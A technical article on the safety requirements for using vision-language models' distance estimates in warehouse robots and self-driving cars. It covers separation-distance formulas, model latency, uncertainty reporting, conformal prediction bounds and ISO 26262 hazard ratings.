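A van parked in the road stays where it is, but a worker may walk towards the robot while the robot is still reacting. Robot engineers deal with this through speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops so that the gap to a person never falls below a calculated minimum. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, calls this minimum the protective separation distance in its specification ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula:

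Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

The table shows the calculation for the warehouse robot, using illustrative values. The person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot drives at 1.0 m/s. Once the brakes act, the robot takes 0.3 s to stop and travels 0.15 m in that time. The last three terms add up to 0.3 m.

| Term | Meaning | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person walks before the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 2.08 m |
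| Sr | Distance the robot travels before its brakes act | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C, Zd, Zr | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before detection, plus the uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 3.53 m |

When nothing measures the person's speed, the specification uses an assumed speed of 1.6 m/s. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) adds that the assumed speed rises to 2.0 m/s when the gap is under half a metre.

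ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications, where a binding annex covers the separation distance. That standard is for workplaces closed to the public, and a robot driving around a warehouse may come under different rules. The same physics still applies, and according to the earlier specification, its principles can be useful for other kinds of robot.

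Each second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the distance needed to stop, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s. If the robot's model correctly places a person at 2.6 m, the robot must react within 0.64 s to stop in time. If the person is really 1.8 m away, the limit is 0.33 s. A robot that reacts in 0.1 s can therefore stop in time despite the 80 cm overestimate in the invented case, while one that takes a full second is too slow even with a perfect estimate. The overestimate changes the outcome only for reaction times between 0.33 s and 0.64 s.

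The VLM's error belongs in Zd, the uncertainty in the person's position. If the VLM's estimate can be 25% too long, a robot that reacts in 0.1 s has to stop at an estimated distance of 1.5 m instead of 1.2 m. A robot that takes 1 s to react has to stop at 4.4 m instead of 3.5 m, so it would stop for nearly everyone in the aisle.

Slower machines that work closer to people can tolerate less error. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) applies the same calculation to a small robot arm moving at 0.3 m/s beside a person assumed to move at 0.8 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.08 s and a sensor uncertainty of 2 cm, the arm needs about 0.35 m of separation. The VLMs that Liu and colleagues asked to place objects in a room had median errors of more than 0.4 m, so replacing the arm's sensor with one of them would more than double that distance.

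A robot can also slow down instead of stopping. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula round to find the highest speed that a measured gap allows. With steady braking at a, a reaction time T, a person approaching at v_h, a gap S and a single allowance C for uncertainty, the result is

v_max = √( v_h² + (a·T)² + 2a(S − C) ) − a·T − v_h

With the robot's values, which imply a deceleration of 3.3 m/s², and a reaction time of one second, the robot can move at up to 0.45 m/s when the gap is 2.6 m. When the gap is 1.8 m, it cannot move safely, because the person can cover 1.6 m before the robot responds and the allowance takes up the rest. A robot acting on the 2.6 m overestimate would therefore keep moving when it should be stopped.

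### How long the models take

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) let four general-purpose models drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in an empty car park, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. The median time between a model's previous tool call and its next motion command was 4.9 s for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 s for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 s for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 s for Claude Fable 5.1. When Astra, the only model to finish the course, was driving, the car had typically moved about 4 m between capturing an image and accepting the command based on it, although it never reached 3 m/s.

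In an earlier version of their test, Ramabadran and colleagues had models plan routes in metres. They abandoned that version partly because the models' estimates of absolute distance were not well enough calibrated. They also tried adjusting each planned path to the car's current position, which stopped the software from rejecting valid turns, but they concluded that this only hid the delay. Their final version shows the model how old each image is.

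Models built for driving respond much faster. In *FlashDrive*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) timed Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter VLA, at 717 ms per frame on a workstation graphics processor. Writing out a line of reasoning, usually about 16 tokens, took 272 ms of that. They cut the total to 151 ms, with little loss of accuracy, by reusing work from earlier frames, drafting several tokens at once and storing numbers less precisely. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares several other driving models, *VLAD* (2025) times a VLM that explains its driving decisions, and *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) times two general VLMs on a data-centre processor. The table converts some of these delays into distance.

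| System | Typical delay | Car's travel at 50 km/h | Gap closed by robot and person at 2.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 107 m | 20 m |
| GPT-6 Astra in the Corolla | 4.9 s | 68 m | 13 m |
| VLAD, long explanation | 3 s | 42 m | 7.8 m |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.85 s | 12 m | 2.2 m |
| VLAD, short explanation | 0.8 s | 11 m | 2.1 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 s | 10 m | 1.9 m |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | 6.0 m | 1.1 m |
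| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 0.15 s | 2.1 m | 0.4 m |
| AutoMoT | 0.12 s | 1.6 m | 0.3 m |
| NVILA | 0.08 s | 1.1 m | 0.2 m |

The table can't rank the models because their processors and tasks differ, but it shows that the choice of model and the length of its answer can matter more than any plausible improvement in accuracy. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* puts the usual target for a vehicle's perception at under 100 ms. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, sets a stricter target of 50 ms and describes it as unmet. AutoMoT has since reported 37 ms in a mode that issues new actions quickly but updates its reasoning less often, so some of the reasoning behind the car's commands may be considerably older than 37 ms.

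A stopping calculation should use the longest delay the system can produce, not an average like these. *DriveMind* (2025) reports an average of 39 ms per control step for a simulated car. That average includes VLM calls that take 2,975 ms each but happen only about once every hundred steps. If the car depended on one of those calls to notice the van, it would travel 41 m at 50 km/h before the answer arrived.

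The delay can be longer than even the longest single call. Bricher and Müller measured the reaction time of a camera-based robot system by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays came when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system had to finish processing that picture before starting on one that showed the light. A VLM that handles one image after another has the same problem. If each call takes 0.7 s, almost 1.4 s can pass before the VLM responds to a person who steps out just after an image is taken. With an exact distance estimate of 2.6 m, the warehouse robot has 0.64 s to react, so each call can take about 0.3 s at most, including the time to send the image and apply the brakes.

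The delay therefore has to be measured from the moment the camera captures the image, as *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends, because a new estimate may rest on old sensor data. A robot may correctly find a corridor clear and then drive into it after someone has entered. The delay also includes the time the robot takes to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a walking robot's stopping time depends on where it is in its stride, so its makers can bound the distance it travels only by using the worst stopping time they have measured.

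A long delay matters less when the obstacle is visible early. If the van is visible from 100 m, the car could take 6 s to respond and still stop. But Theodoridis and colleagues found that small VLMs miss more pedestrians as distance grows, and some dangers can't be seen early. If a worker steps out from behind a pallet 2 m ahead, only a fast response or a lower speed helps.

### Which errors do harm

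An overestimate usually does more harm than an underestimate of the same size, and the ratio between the two determines how cautious the robot should be. Suppose a metre of overestimate does c_o units of harm and a metre of underestimate does c_u. The distance d that minimises the expected harm is then the one for which

P(true distance < d) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If overestimates are 99 times as harmful as underestimates, the robot should act on a distance low enough that the true distance is shorter only 1% of the time. The model's best guess is about as likely to be too long as too short, so it is far too high for this purpose. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole movements, judging each possible action by a low quantile of its smallest predicted safety margin.

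Caution also slows production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that recalculated its protective distance every 0.1 s. Safety interventions made its production time 11% longer. A VLM with a larger error and a longer delay needs a larger protective distance and would stop the robot more often. Staff who tire of needless stops may also try to switch the safety function off.

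Small errors often have no effect, but a rare large one can cause a crash. If the model in the car with the half-second delay always overestimates distance by 10%, the car stops in time on every approach. A second model is exact on 99 approaches in 100 and doubles the distance on the other one. Its mean error is only 1%, but when it doubles the distance, the van it places at 30 m is really 15 m away, and the car hits it at about 35 km/h.

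Other actions tolerate quite different amounts of error. A gripper that opens to 80 mm around a box 60 mm wide has 10 mm of clearance on each side, so a sideways error of 2 cm makes it hit the box. Distance errors in either direction are also harmful, because an arm that reaches too far knocks the box over and one that stops short misses it. Much larger errors are acceptable when choosing a route. If the robot only needs to know whether a worker is blocking this aisle or the next one, an error of a metre or more may not matter. A VLM with a typical error of half a metre could therefore be accurate enough for choosing the aisle but far too inaccurate for picking up the box.

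### Writing the requirement

A requirement for the warehouse robot needs a bound on the error, a probability of exceeding it, a time limit and the ODD in which all of these apply. Suppose the maker expects to get the longest reaction time down to 0.4 s. The protective separation distance is then 1.97 m, or about 2 m. If the maker allows for an overestimate of up to 0.5 m, the robot has to stop at any stated distance of 2.5 m or less. The requirement might read:

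> When the robot travels at up to 1.0 m/s on level, lit aisles among adults walking at up to 1.6 m/s, the distance supplied to its stop function shall overestimate the true gap to the nearest part of any person by more than 0.5 m in no more than 1 in 100,000 encounters in which that gap falls to 2 m. A person the model fails to report counts as an overestimate of more than 0.5 m. The brakes shall act within 0.4 s of the gap reaching 2 m, including the wait for the next image. If the newest estimate comes from an image more than 0.4 s old, the robot shall stop.

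All the numbers are illustrative, but a maker can derive each one. A robot that meets people at close range 100 times a day for 250 working days has 25,000 encounters a year. If its distance error exceeds the bound in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, that happens about once every four years for one robot and about twelve times a year for a fleet of fifty. Not all of these errors would lead to a collision, since few people walk straight at a robot at full speed. Whether twelve a year is acceptable depends on how badly the robot could hurt someone. Robot standards include a separate rating for how reliably the stop function must work.

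The requirement counts encounters instead of images because errors in successive images tend to be correlated. A model that misjudges the distance to a kneeling worker in one image will probably misjudge it in the next ten, so every estimate in an encounter could be wrong even if the error rate per image is low. The last sentence of the requirement ensures that the count includes people the model missed.

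The invented report of 2.6 m for a person at 1.8 m fails this standard. It is 0.8 m too long, and the robot would drive on because 2.6 m is above its 2.5 m limit. The car has a different tolerance. With delay limited to half a second, it can tolerate a stated 30 m that is up to 30% too long at 50 km/h on a dry road. In the rain, the maker would have to lower the speed or start braking at a longer stated distance.

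## What should a report of uncertainty contain?

The requirement for the warehouse robot limits how often its distance estimate may be more than 0.5 m too long. A controller that receives only "2.6 m" has to respond the same way whether the estimate is reliable or doubtful. If it also received a lower bound, such as "at least 2.0 m", it could slow down when the bound is short and drive on when it is long. The report also needs to give the bound's coverage, the share of cases in which it holds, because "at least 2.0 m" could be true 95% of the time or 60%.

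### What a measurement report includes

The main international rules are in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known as the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement. A measurement result is complete only with a statement of its uncertainty, and the quantity must be defined precisely enough for the accuracy required. For example, a steel bar's length to the nearest micrometre means little without the temperature and pressure, since both affect it. "Person about 2.6 m away" leaves much more unspecified, including which points on the robot and the person the distance is between.

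The usual procedure splits the uncertainty into components and expresses each as a standard deviation, u. For independent components that each shift the result directly, the combined uncertainty u_c and the reported uncertainty U are

u_c = √(u₁² + u₂² + …) and U = k × u_c

U, the figure after the ± sign, is the combined uncertainty multiplied by k, which is typically 2 to 3. For example, the stereo camera with lenses 12 cm apart might view a person at 2.6 m. If matching the two pictures contributes an uncertainty of half a pixel, or 3.5 cm, and a slightly loose mount contributes 2 cm, the combined uncertainty is 4 cm. With k = 2, the result is 2.60 ± 0.08 m, a range that contains the true distance about 95% of the time if the errors follow a normal distribution. NIST, the US standards agency, requires its reports to explain how each component was evaluated and to give the basis for any stated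 level of confidence.

A VLM's estimate doesn't fit this procedure, because it has no measured components for an engineer to list. The model's errors may also include rare, very large ones, and a multiple of the standard deviation is a poor guide to how often those occur. The maker has to compare the model's estimates with true distances instead, and report what the comparison supports. For the robot, a full report might look like this:

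| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate and lower bound | 2.6 m, at least 2.0 m |
| Coverage | The bound holds in 95% of encounters |
| Reference points and frame | Robot's front edge to the nearest part of the person, in the robot's own coordinates |
| Time of the image | 0.3 s ago |
| Conditions | Lit aisles, adults standing or walking, this camera, model version and prompt |
| Status | Distance determined |

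A report should state when the distance was estimated, because the gap may have shrunk since then. It should also state the conditions in which its coverage (how often the true distance falls within the reported range) was measured, because coverage may differ in other conditions. NIST's reported uncertainty for a reference weight normally excludes anything that may happen to the weight on its way to the customer, such as damage. Error figures from a model's developer have a similar limit, because they describe only the developer's test pictures.

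### When the status should be "cannot determine"

The last row of the table needs an option for cases in which the picture doesn't contain the answer. Models are unreliable at choosing it, and the strongest explorer that Liu and colleagues tested never declined a question while exploring. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability by placing furniture between the camera and a target in 240 computer-generated indoor scenes. They asked eight VLMs about the target's position, depth order and size relative to other objects. When less than 5% of the target remained visible, the correct answer was "Cannot determine".

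GPT-4o gave that answer on 64% of the unanswerable questions but got only 44% of the answerable ones right. GPT-5-mini gave it on only 8% of the unanswerable questions but got 66% of the answerable ones right. Gemini-3.0-Flash had the best balance, at 51% and 63%. Prompting GPT-5-mini to check first whether the target was visible raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8% to 30% but lowered its score on answerable ones from 66% to 55%. The prompt seems to have made the model more cautious on both kinds of question.

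None of these questions required an answer in metres, and newer models may do better. Still, a maker shouldn't rely on the model alone to set the status. An ordinary program can set it to "cannot determine" when the picture is too dark or too old, or when a separate person detector finds someone missing from the VLM's output.

### Where a figure for uncertainty can come from

No published tests seem to measure how often a VLM's interval for a distance contains the true distance. The closest evidence comes from language models that estimate other quantities and from VLMs that answer spatial questions without units.

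The simplest method is to ask the model for a range. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked small commercial language models questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give ranges that would contain the right power of ten 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time. On average, the 99% ranges contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. For example, raising the target from 90% to 99% raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage only from 63% to 64%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports even lower coverage for eleven models that estimated population statistics such as disease rates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently help.

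Developers can also train a model to rate its own answers. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trained a small VLM to give separate confidence scores for what it saw and for its reasoning, and the calibration error fell to about 0.1. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, so with an error of 0.1, answers rated at 95% might be right 85% of the time. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether such scores depend on the preceding reasoning by varying parts of it. In an eight-billion-parameter VLM without calibration training, visual confidence barely changed in 64 to 73% of cases. After the same kind of calibration training, the share rose to between 70 and 79%, so the training had improved average calibration without tying the scores more closely to the reasoning. A confidence score for a distance also needs a tolerance, because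 "90% confident in 2.6 m" is meaningless unless someone specifies how close counts as right.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation to collect. If a model gives "2" a probability of 0.7 as the first digit and "6" a probability of 0.3 after the decimal point, then "2.6" has a probability of about 0.21. Repeating this for the other possible answers gives a distribution, from which a program can calculate a lower bound. When Epstein and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, using whole-number answers, coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% for targets of 90%, 95% and 99%. That is a large improvement over the stated ranges, but at the 99% target the true distance still fell outside the range ten times as often as it should have.

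*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the answer with variation in wording. For example, the probability of a single distance is split between "2.6 m" and "260 cm". Token probabilities also can't separate uncertainty caused by an ambiguous image from uncertainty caused by gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data reduces only the latter.

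Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem, because a program can convert all the answers to metres and calculate their spread. But the spread can't reveal an error that all the answers share. Bhat and Yamasaki turned randomness off when they tested whether models' answers agreed across views, so repeated calls on one picture should give no spread, however large the error. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a small network to estimate the spread of a language model's numerical answers from its internal activity, without repeated calls. This would suit a robot with little time to spare, but it would still miss errors that all the answers share. Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, combine the variety of a VLM's answers with a measure of how ambiguous its input is. Their score predicts whether an answer is correct, so it could help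 rank estimates from safe to doubtful, but it doesn't give a bound in metres.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates how much the answer depends on chance differences in training. Running several large VLMs for every picture would be slow or expensive. In *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for training by freezing an image classifier and training only small added parts. They produced up to 1,800 versions in about half an hour on one graphics processor. But versions that share a frozen classifier may also share its errors.

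A network can instead learn to output a bound directly. It is trained with the pinball loss, which gives a penalty of τ for each metre by which the true distance exceeds the prediction, and 1 − τ for each metre by which it falls short. With τ = 0.05, the best prediction is a distance that the true one falls below only 5% of the time. *Language as Prior, Vision as Calibration* (2026) describes a learned range for depth networks. A caption such as "a small kitchen" sets the range of plausible scales for the scene, and the image selects a point within it. Both the bound and the range can be wrong on images unlike those used in training.

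Evidence from outside the VLM may be more useful than anything the model reports about itself. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) used a separate detector to locate objects and a small classifier to predict from their geometry whether a VLM's answer was right. This worked better than the VLM's stated confidence and its consistency across five prompts. The test used 312 pictures, two old models and relations such as "left" and "near", so it is weak evidence about distance estimates in metres. A robot with a second sensor can check a VLM's answers in a similar way.

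### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to produce a bound with a chosen coverage. In its common "split" form, the maker sets aside some labelled cases for calibration and keeps them out of training. For the robot, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n encounters in which the model gives a distance ŷ and an accurate instrument, such as a lidar, gives the true distance y.
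2. Score each encounter by dividing the stated distance by the true one, s = ŷ / y. A score of 1.2 is a 20% overestimate.
3. Choose α, the acceptable share of failures, and sort the scores. Take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. For each new estimate, report ŷ / q as the lower bound.

With n = 199 and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 1.30, a stated distance of 2.6 m gives a bound of 2.6 / 1.30 = 2.0 m.

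The bound fails only if the new encounter's score is above q. If this encounter comes from the same source as the 199 calibration encounters, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 190 is therefore 190/200, or 95%, and ties can only raise this. This result holds even if the model is poor or its errors aren't normally distributed, although a poor model gets a larger q and therefore a shorter bound.

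A person the model fails to report gets an infinite score, because the robot will act as if the aisle were empty. If the model misses ten people in the 199 encounters, the 190th score is infinite, and the method can't give a useful bound at 95%.

Conformal prediction has corrected the coverage of stated ranges in text-only tests. Epstein and colleagues used it to widen the models' ranges and got close to the target coverage at every level. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports the same kind of correction. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a similar scaling factor to enlarge the shape that a robot's sensors report for an obstacle until it covers the real one. The controller then steers around the enlarged shape.

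In the invented case, however, the person is 1.8 m away, so the score is 2.6 / 1.8 = 1.44, and this is one of the 5% of cases where the bound fails. With a reaction time of 0.4 s, the robot needs 1.97 m to stop safely, so it keeps driving when the bound is 2.0 m. A 95% bound is too weak for a safety function on a robot that encounters people a hundred times a day.

Higher coverage needs far more data. For α = 0.001, n must be at least 999. With 998 cases, k is 999, and the set has no 999th score. In this situation, *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), which uses a conformal bound on how far a VLA's action departs from an expert's, sets the bound to infinity. The equivalent for the robot is a distance bound of zero. Even with 999 cases, q is the largest score in the set, so a single bad estimate determines it.

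The robot's requirement allows 1 failure in 100,000 encounters, so calibration would take at least 99,999 encounters. The fleet of fifty robots could collect them in about a month, but a lidar would have to measure the true distances and another system would have to stop the robots in the meantime.

### What the 95% leaves open

The guarantee is an average over encounters. Suppose 90% of the people in the aisles are standing and 10% are kneeling. If the bound holds for 98% of those standing and 68% of those kneeling, overall coverage is the guaranteed 95%, but coverage for a worker who often kneels is much lower.

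Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) point out in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* that no method can guarantee coverage separately for every possible picture. Localised methods are meant to come closer to this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. In image classification, Fuchs and colleagues found that the obvious measure of resemblance, the similarity of a VLM's internal features, brought no improvement on its own. A transformed version of that similarity produced smaller sets of possible labels at the same average coverage.

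A simpler option is to use a separate q for each group, such as one for standing people and one for kneeling people. Each group then needs its own calibration cases, and the robot has to recognise which group a person belongs to. If it mistakes a kneeling person for a box, it will use the wrong q or none.

Margins can also vary with the surroundings. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to set a wider safety margin in difficult places and a narrower one in open space. In path-planning trials with sensor faults, such as glass that the lidar missed, 91.5% of runs succeeded and paths were 4.5% longer than without a margin. With a fixed conformal margin, 87.8% of runs succeeded and paths were 12.2% longer. However, 8.5% of the adaptive method's runs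 still failed, and it spent more of its path within 20 cm of obstacles, 2.9% compared with 1.8%. Its formal guarantee also holds only on average.

The average also extends over possible calibration sets. A maker who happens to collect 199 easy encounters gets a q that is too small. With n = 199 and a target of 95%, the true coverage will be below about 92% for roughly one calibration set in twenty. A larger set reduces this risk. A maker can also choose a higher k, so that coverage is at least 95% for nearly all calibration sets, though the bounds will then be shorter.

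### One score for each encounter

Calibration must count encounters, not images, because errors in successive images are correlated and the robot's requirement is also stated per encounter. Filming a single worker for 199 frames provides evidence about one encounter, even if each frame is treated as a calibration case. With ten encounters, split conformal prediction can guarantee at most 10/11 coverage, or about 91%, for the next one, however many frames each encounter contains.

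*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, September 2026) studies uncertainty in robots that follow written directions through a building. At each step, the robot's model gives a probability to every possible next move. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of moves that should include the correct one. The standard method pools the steps from all routes as if they were independent. Episode-normalized conformal prediction (ENCP) instead gives each route a single score, that of its worst step. If the threshold set from these scores covers a route's worst step, it also covers every other step on that route.

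ENCP also adjusts for the model's confidence by dividing each step's score by 2 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely move. When the model is less sure, the divisor is larger, so more moves enter the set.

The table shows results for DUET, one of the four navigation models, with the simplest score. The team calibrated on buildings from the model's training data and tested on new ones. Coverage here is the average share of steps on a route for which the set included the correct move.

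| Target | Pooled steps: coverage | Pooled steps: moves in set | ENCP: coverage | ENCP: moves in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |

ENCP exceeds these targets because its guarantee applies to whole routes, a stricter standard than the average step. But a set of six or seven moves gives the robot little help in choosing a direction.

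ENCP works only with a finite list of moves, but the warehouse robot's maker can still use its main idea and score each encounter by its largest ratio of stated to true distance across all the images. Suppose this raises q from 1.30 to 1.45. The bound for a stated 2.6 m then falls from 2.0 m to 1.8 m, which would just cover the invented overestimate. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) calibrate over whole sequences for the same reason, in a system where a VLM chooses among a robot arm's possible actions.

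### When conditions change

The ranking argument assumes that calibration and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter statistically. Feliren and colleagues met this condition in one test of ENCP by drawing the calibration and test routes at random from the same pool. Whole-route coverage was then within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. When they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, whole-route coverage fell below the target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The step averages in the table do not show this shortfall. Whole-route coverage matters more for a robot near people, because an error at a single step can be enough to make it hit someone.

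For the warehouse robot, a new building, a replacement camera, winter lighting, a model update or a change in the prompt could each break the assumption. The maker can recalibrate after each change, but that takes time and new measurements.

If only the mix of cases changes, reweighting the calibration data can help. Suppose kneeling people make up 2% of the calibration encounters but 10% of those in a new warehouse. The maker can give each kneeling case five times its former weight and slightly reduce the weight of the rest. Feliren and colleagues note that this correction requires the ratio between old and new frequencies. It also can't help if nobody knelt in the calibration data. Other methods calculate the most that coverage could fall because of the shift, but they require some idea of how large the shift is.

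Another group of methods updates the margin during operation. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes earlier collision-avoidance systems that learn the size of their forecasting errors within a single run. Typically, the system widens the margin each time the bound fails and narrows it slightly each time the bound holds. This suits forecasts because the robot soon sees where a person went, but it needs a second sensor to find the error in a distance estimate. The margin also widens only after a failure, so the change comes too late to protect the person involved.

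### What the controller should do with a wide interval

A controller needs no special rule for slowing down if it calculates speed from the lower bound instead of the estimate. The table applies the speed formula for a measured gap, assuming a robot reaction time of 0.4 s, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and an allowance of 0.3 m.

| Lower bound | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s |
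| 1.5 m | 0.58 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.07 m/s |
| 0.94 m or less | 0 (stop) |

If q is 1.30, a distance estimate of 2.6 m lets the robot continue at its full speed of 1.0 m/s. If q is 1.73 because the person is partly hidden, the same estimate gives a bound of 1.5 m, and the robot slows to 0.58 m/s. Slowing down also gives the robot more time to take another picture.

A new viewpoint often helps more than further processing of the old picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pairs of objects photographed from one side, so that the nearer object looked larger than it should. Adding a second view raised the share of correct size comparisons from 25% to 51%. Adding a depth map to the original picture raised it only to 33%, and also raised the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance from 57% to 65%.

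The model can't be relied on to request the second view. When told to choose the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 succeeded 71% of the time. Its success rate was 29% when it first had to either judge the sizes correctly or recognise that it needed another view. An ordinary program should therefore trigger the second view whenever the bound is too short for the planned speed.

If each of the two looks has a 95% bound and the controller keeps the longer bound, the chance of failure can reach 10%, because an error in either look may be enough to cause a failure. Keeping the shorter bound is safe but gains no speed. It is better to calibrate the two-look procedure as a whole.

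Asking a person works for decisions that can wait. Feliren and colleagues simulated a robot that requested the correct move whenever its set of possible moves was too large. Using the navigation model DUET, the robot completed 71% of routes without help, 77% with help on 6% of steps, 91% with help on 32%, and 99% with help on 69%. A real robot would probably complete fewer routes, because the simulated helper never made a mistake and the team chose the limits on set size after seeing the test results.

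Yuan and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a robot to ask for help. Their VLM compares the user's instruction with several possible actions and a "none of the above" option. If the calibrated set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and later learns from the correction. Calibration improved results in ambiguous situations by 30% over earlier methods that relied on the VLM's choice. The warehouse robot could use the same approach to ask which aisle to take, but a remote supervisor takes seconds to answer, so the robot should stop before asking if a person is close.

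A robot or vehicle should stop when it has no valid bound. A status of "cannot determine" should count as a bound of zero unless another sensor shows that the path is clear. The same applies when the scene is unlike those used for calibration. Lyu and colleagues detect such situations by measuring how much a VLA's internal activity differs from its usual pattern in successful runs, and their method can pause the robot when the difference exceeds a threshold. They describe this check as a supplement to the robot's low-level safety controllers. The check runs only as often as the VLA does, which may be too slow to protect a person who steps out suddenly.

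The car has fewer options, since it can't ask anyone for help at 50 km/h, and a sudden stop may endanger the driver behind. If its own calibration also gave q = 1.30, a stated 30 m would mean at least 23 m, which is just enough to stop from 50 km/h with a half-second delay. If glare or rain raised q to 2, the lower bound would be 15 m, and the car would need to have slowed to about 39 km/h by the time the model reported the van at 30 m. The car therefore has to start slowing when visibility gets worse, before the model reports a van.

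## Does ISO 26262 cover a wrong estimate from a model that is working as built?

ISO 26262 mostly doesn't cover this kind of error. It is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. When the car's VLM puts the van at 30 m and it is 22 m away, the camera, the processor and the code may all be working as their makers intended. The standard does cover the parts around the model that can break, and its method of rating hazards determines how strict the evidence for a braking function has to be.

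### Rating the hazard

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) sets a fixed order for the early work: define the item, analyse its hazards, then write a functional safety concept. An item is one or more systems that together provide a vehicle function. In this example, the item is the automatic braking system for obstacles, which includes the front camera, the computer that runs the VLM, the program that compares the VLM's stated distance with the car's speed, and the connection to the brakes. The example assumes that the car drives itself and that nobody inside is watching the road.

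The engineers then work out how the item could misbehave and in which driving situations that would hurt someone. They rate each combination, or hazardous event, on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (the situation almost never arises) to E4 (it arises very often), and controllability from C0 (people can easily avoid the harm) to C3 (they often can't). The ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict the standard's requirements are. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Events with a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, need only ordinary quality management (QM).

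| Hazardous event (illustrative ratings) | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car at 50 km/h doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same, with a driver watching the road | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Self-driving car brakes hard for no reason, with another car behind it | S2 | E4 | C2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| Car with an attentive driver doesn't brake in a queue at 10 km/h | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |

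The severity of hitting the van depends on who could be hurt. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a method that estimates severity from the change in velocity during the crash. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a 2.5-tonne van at 50 km/h and the two stay together after the impact, the car's speed drops by about 31 km/h. People wearing seat belts usually survive such a crash, so an engineer who considered only the car's passengers might choose S2. But a courier may be standing at the van's rear doors, and a car at 50 km/h could easily kill them, so S3 is the safer choice.

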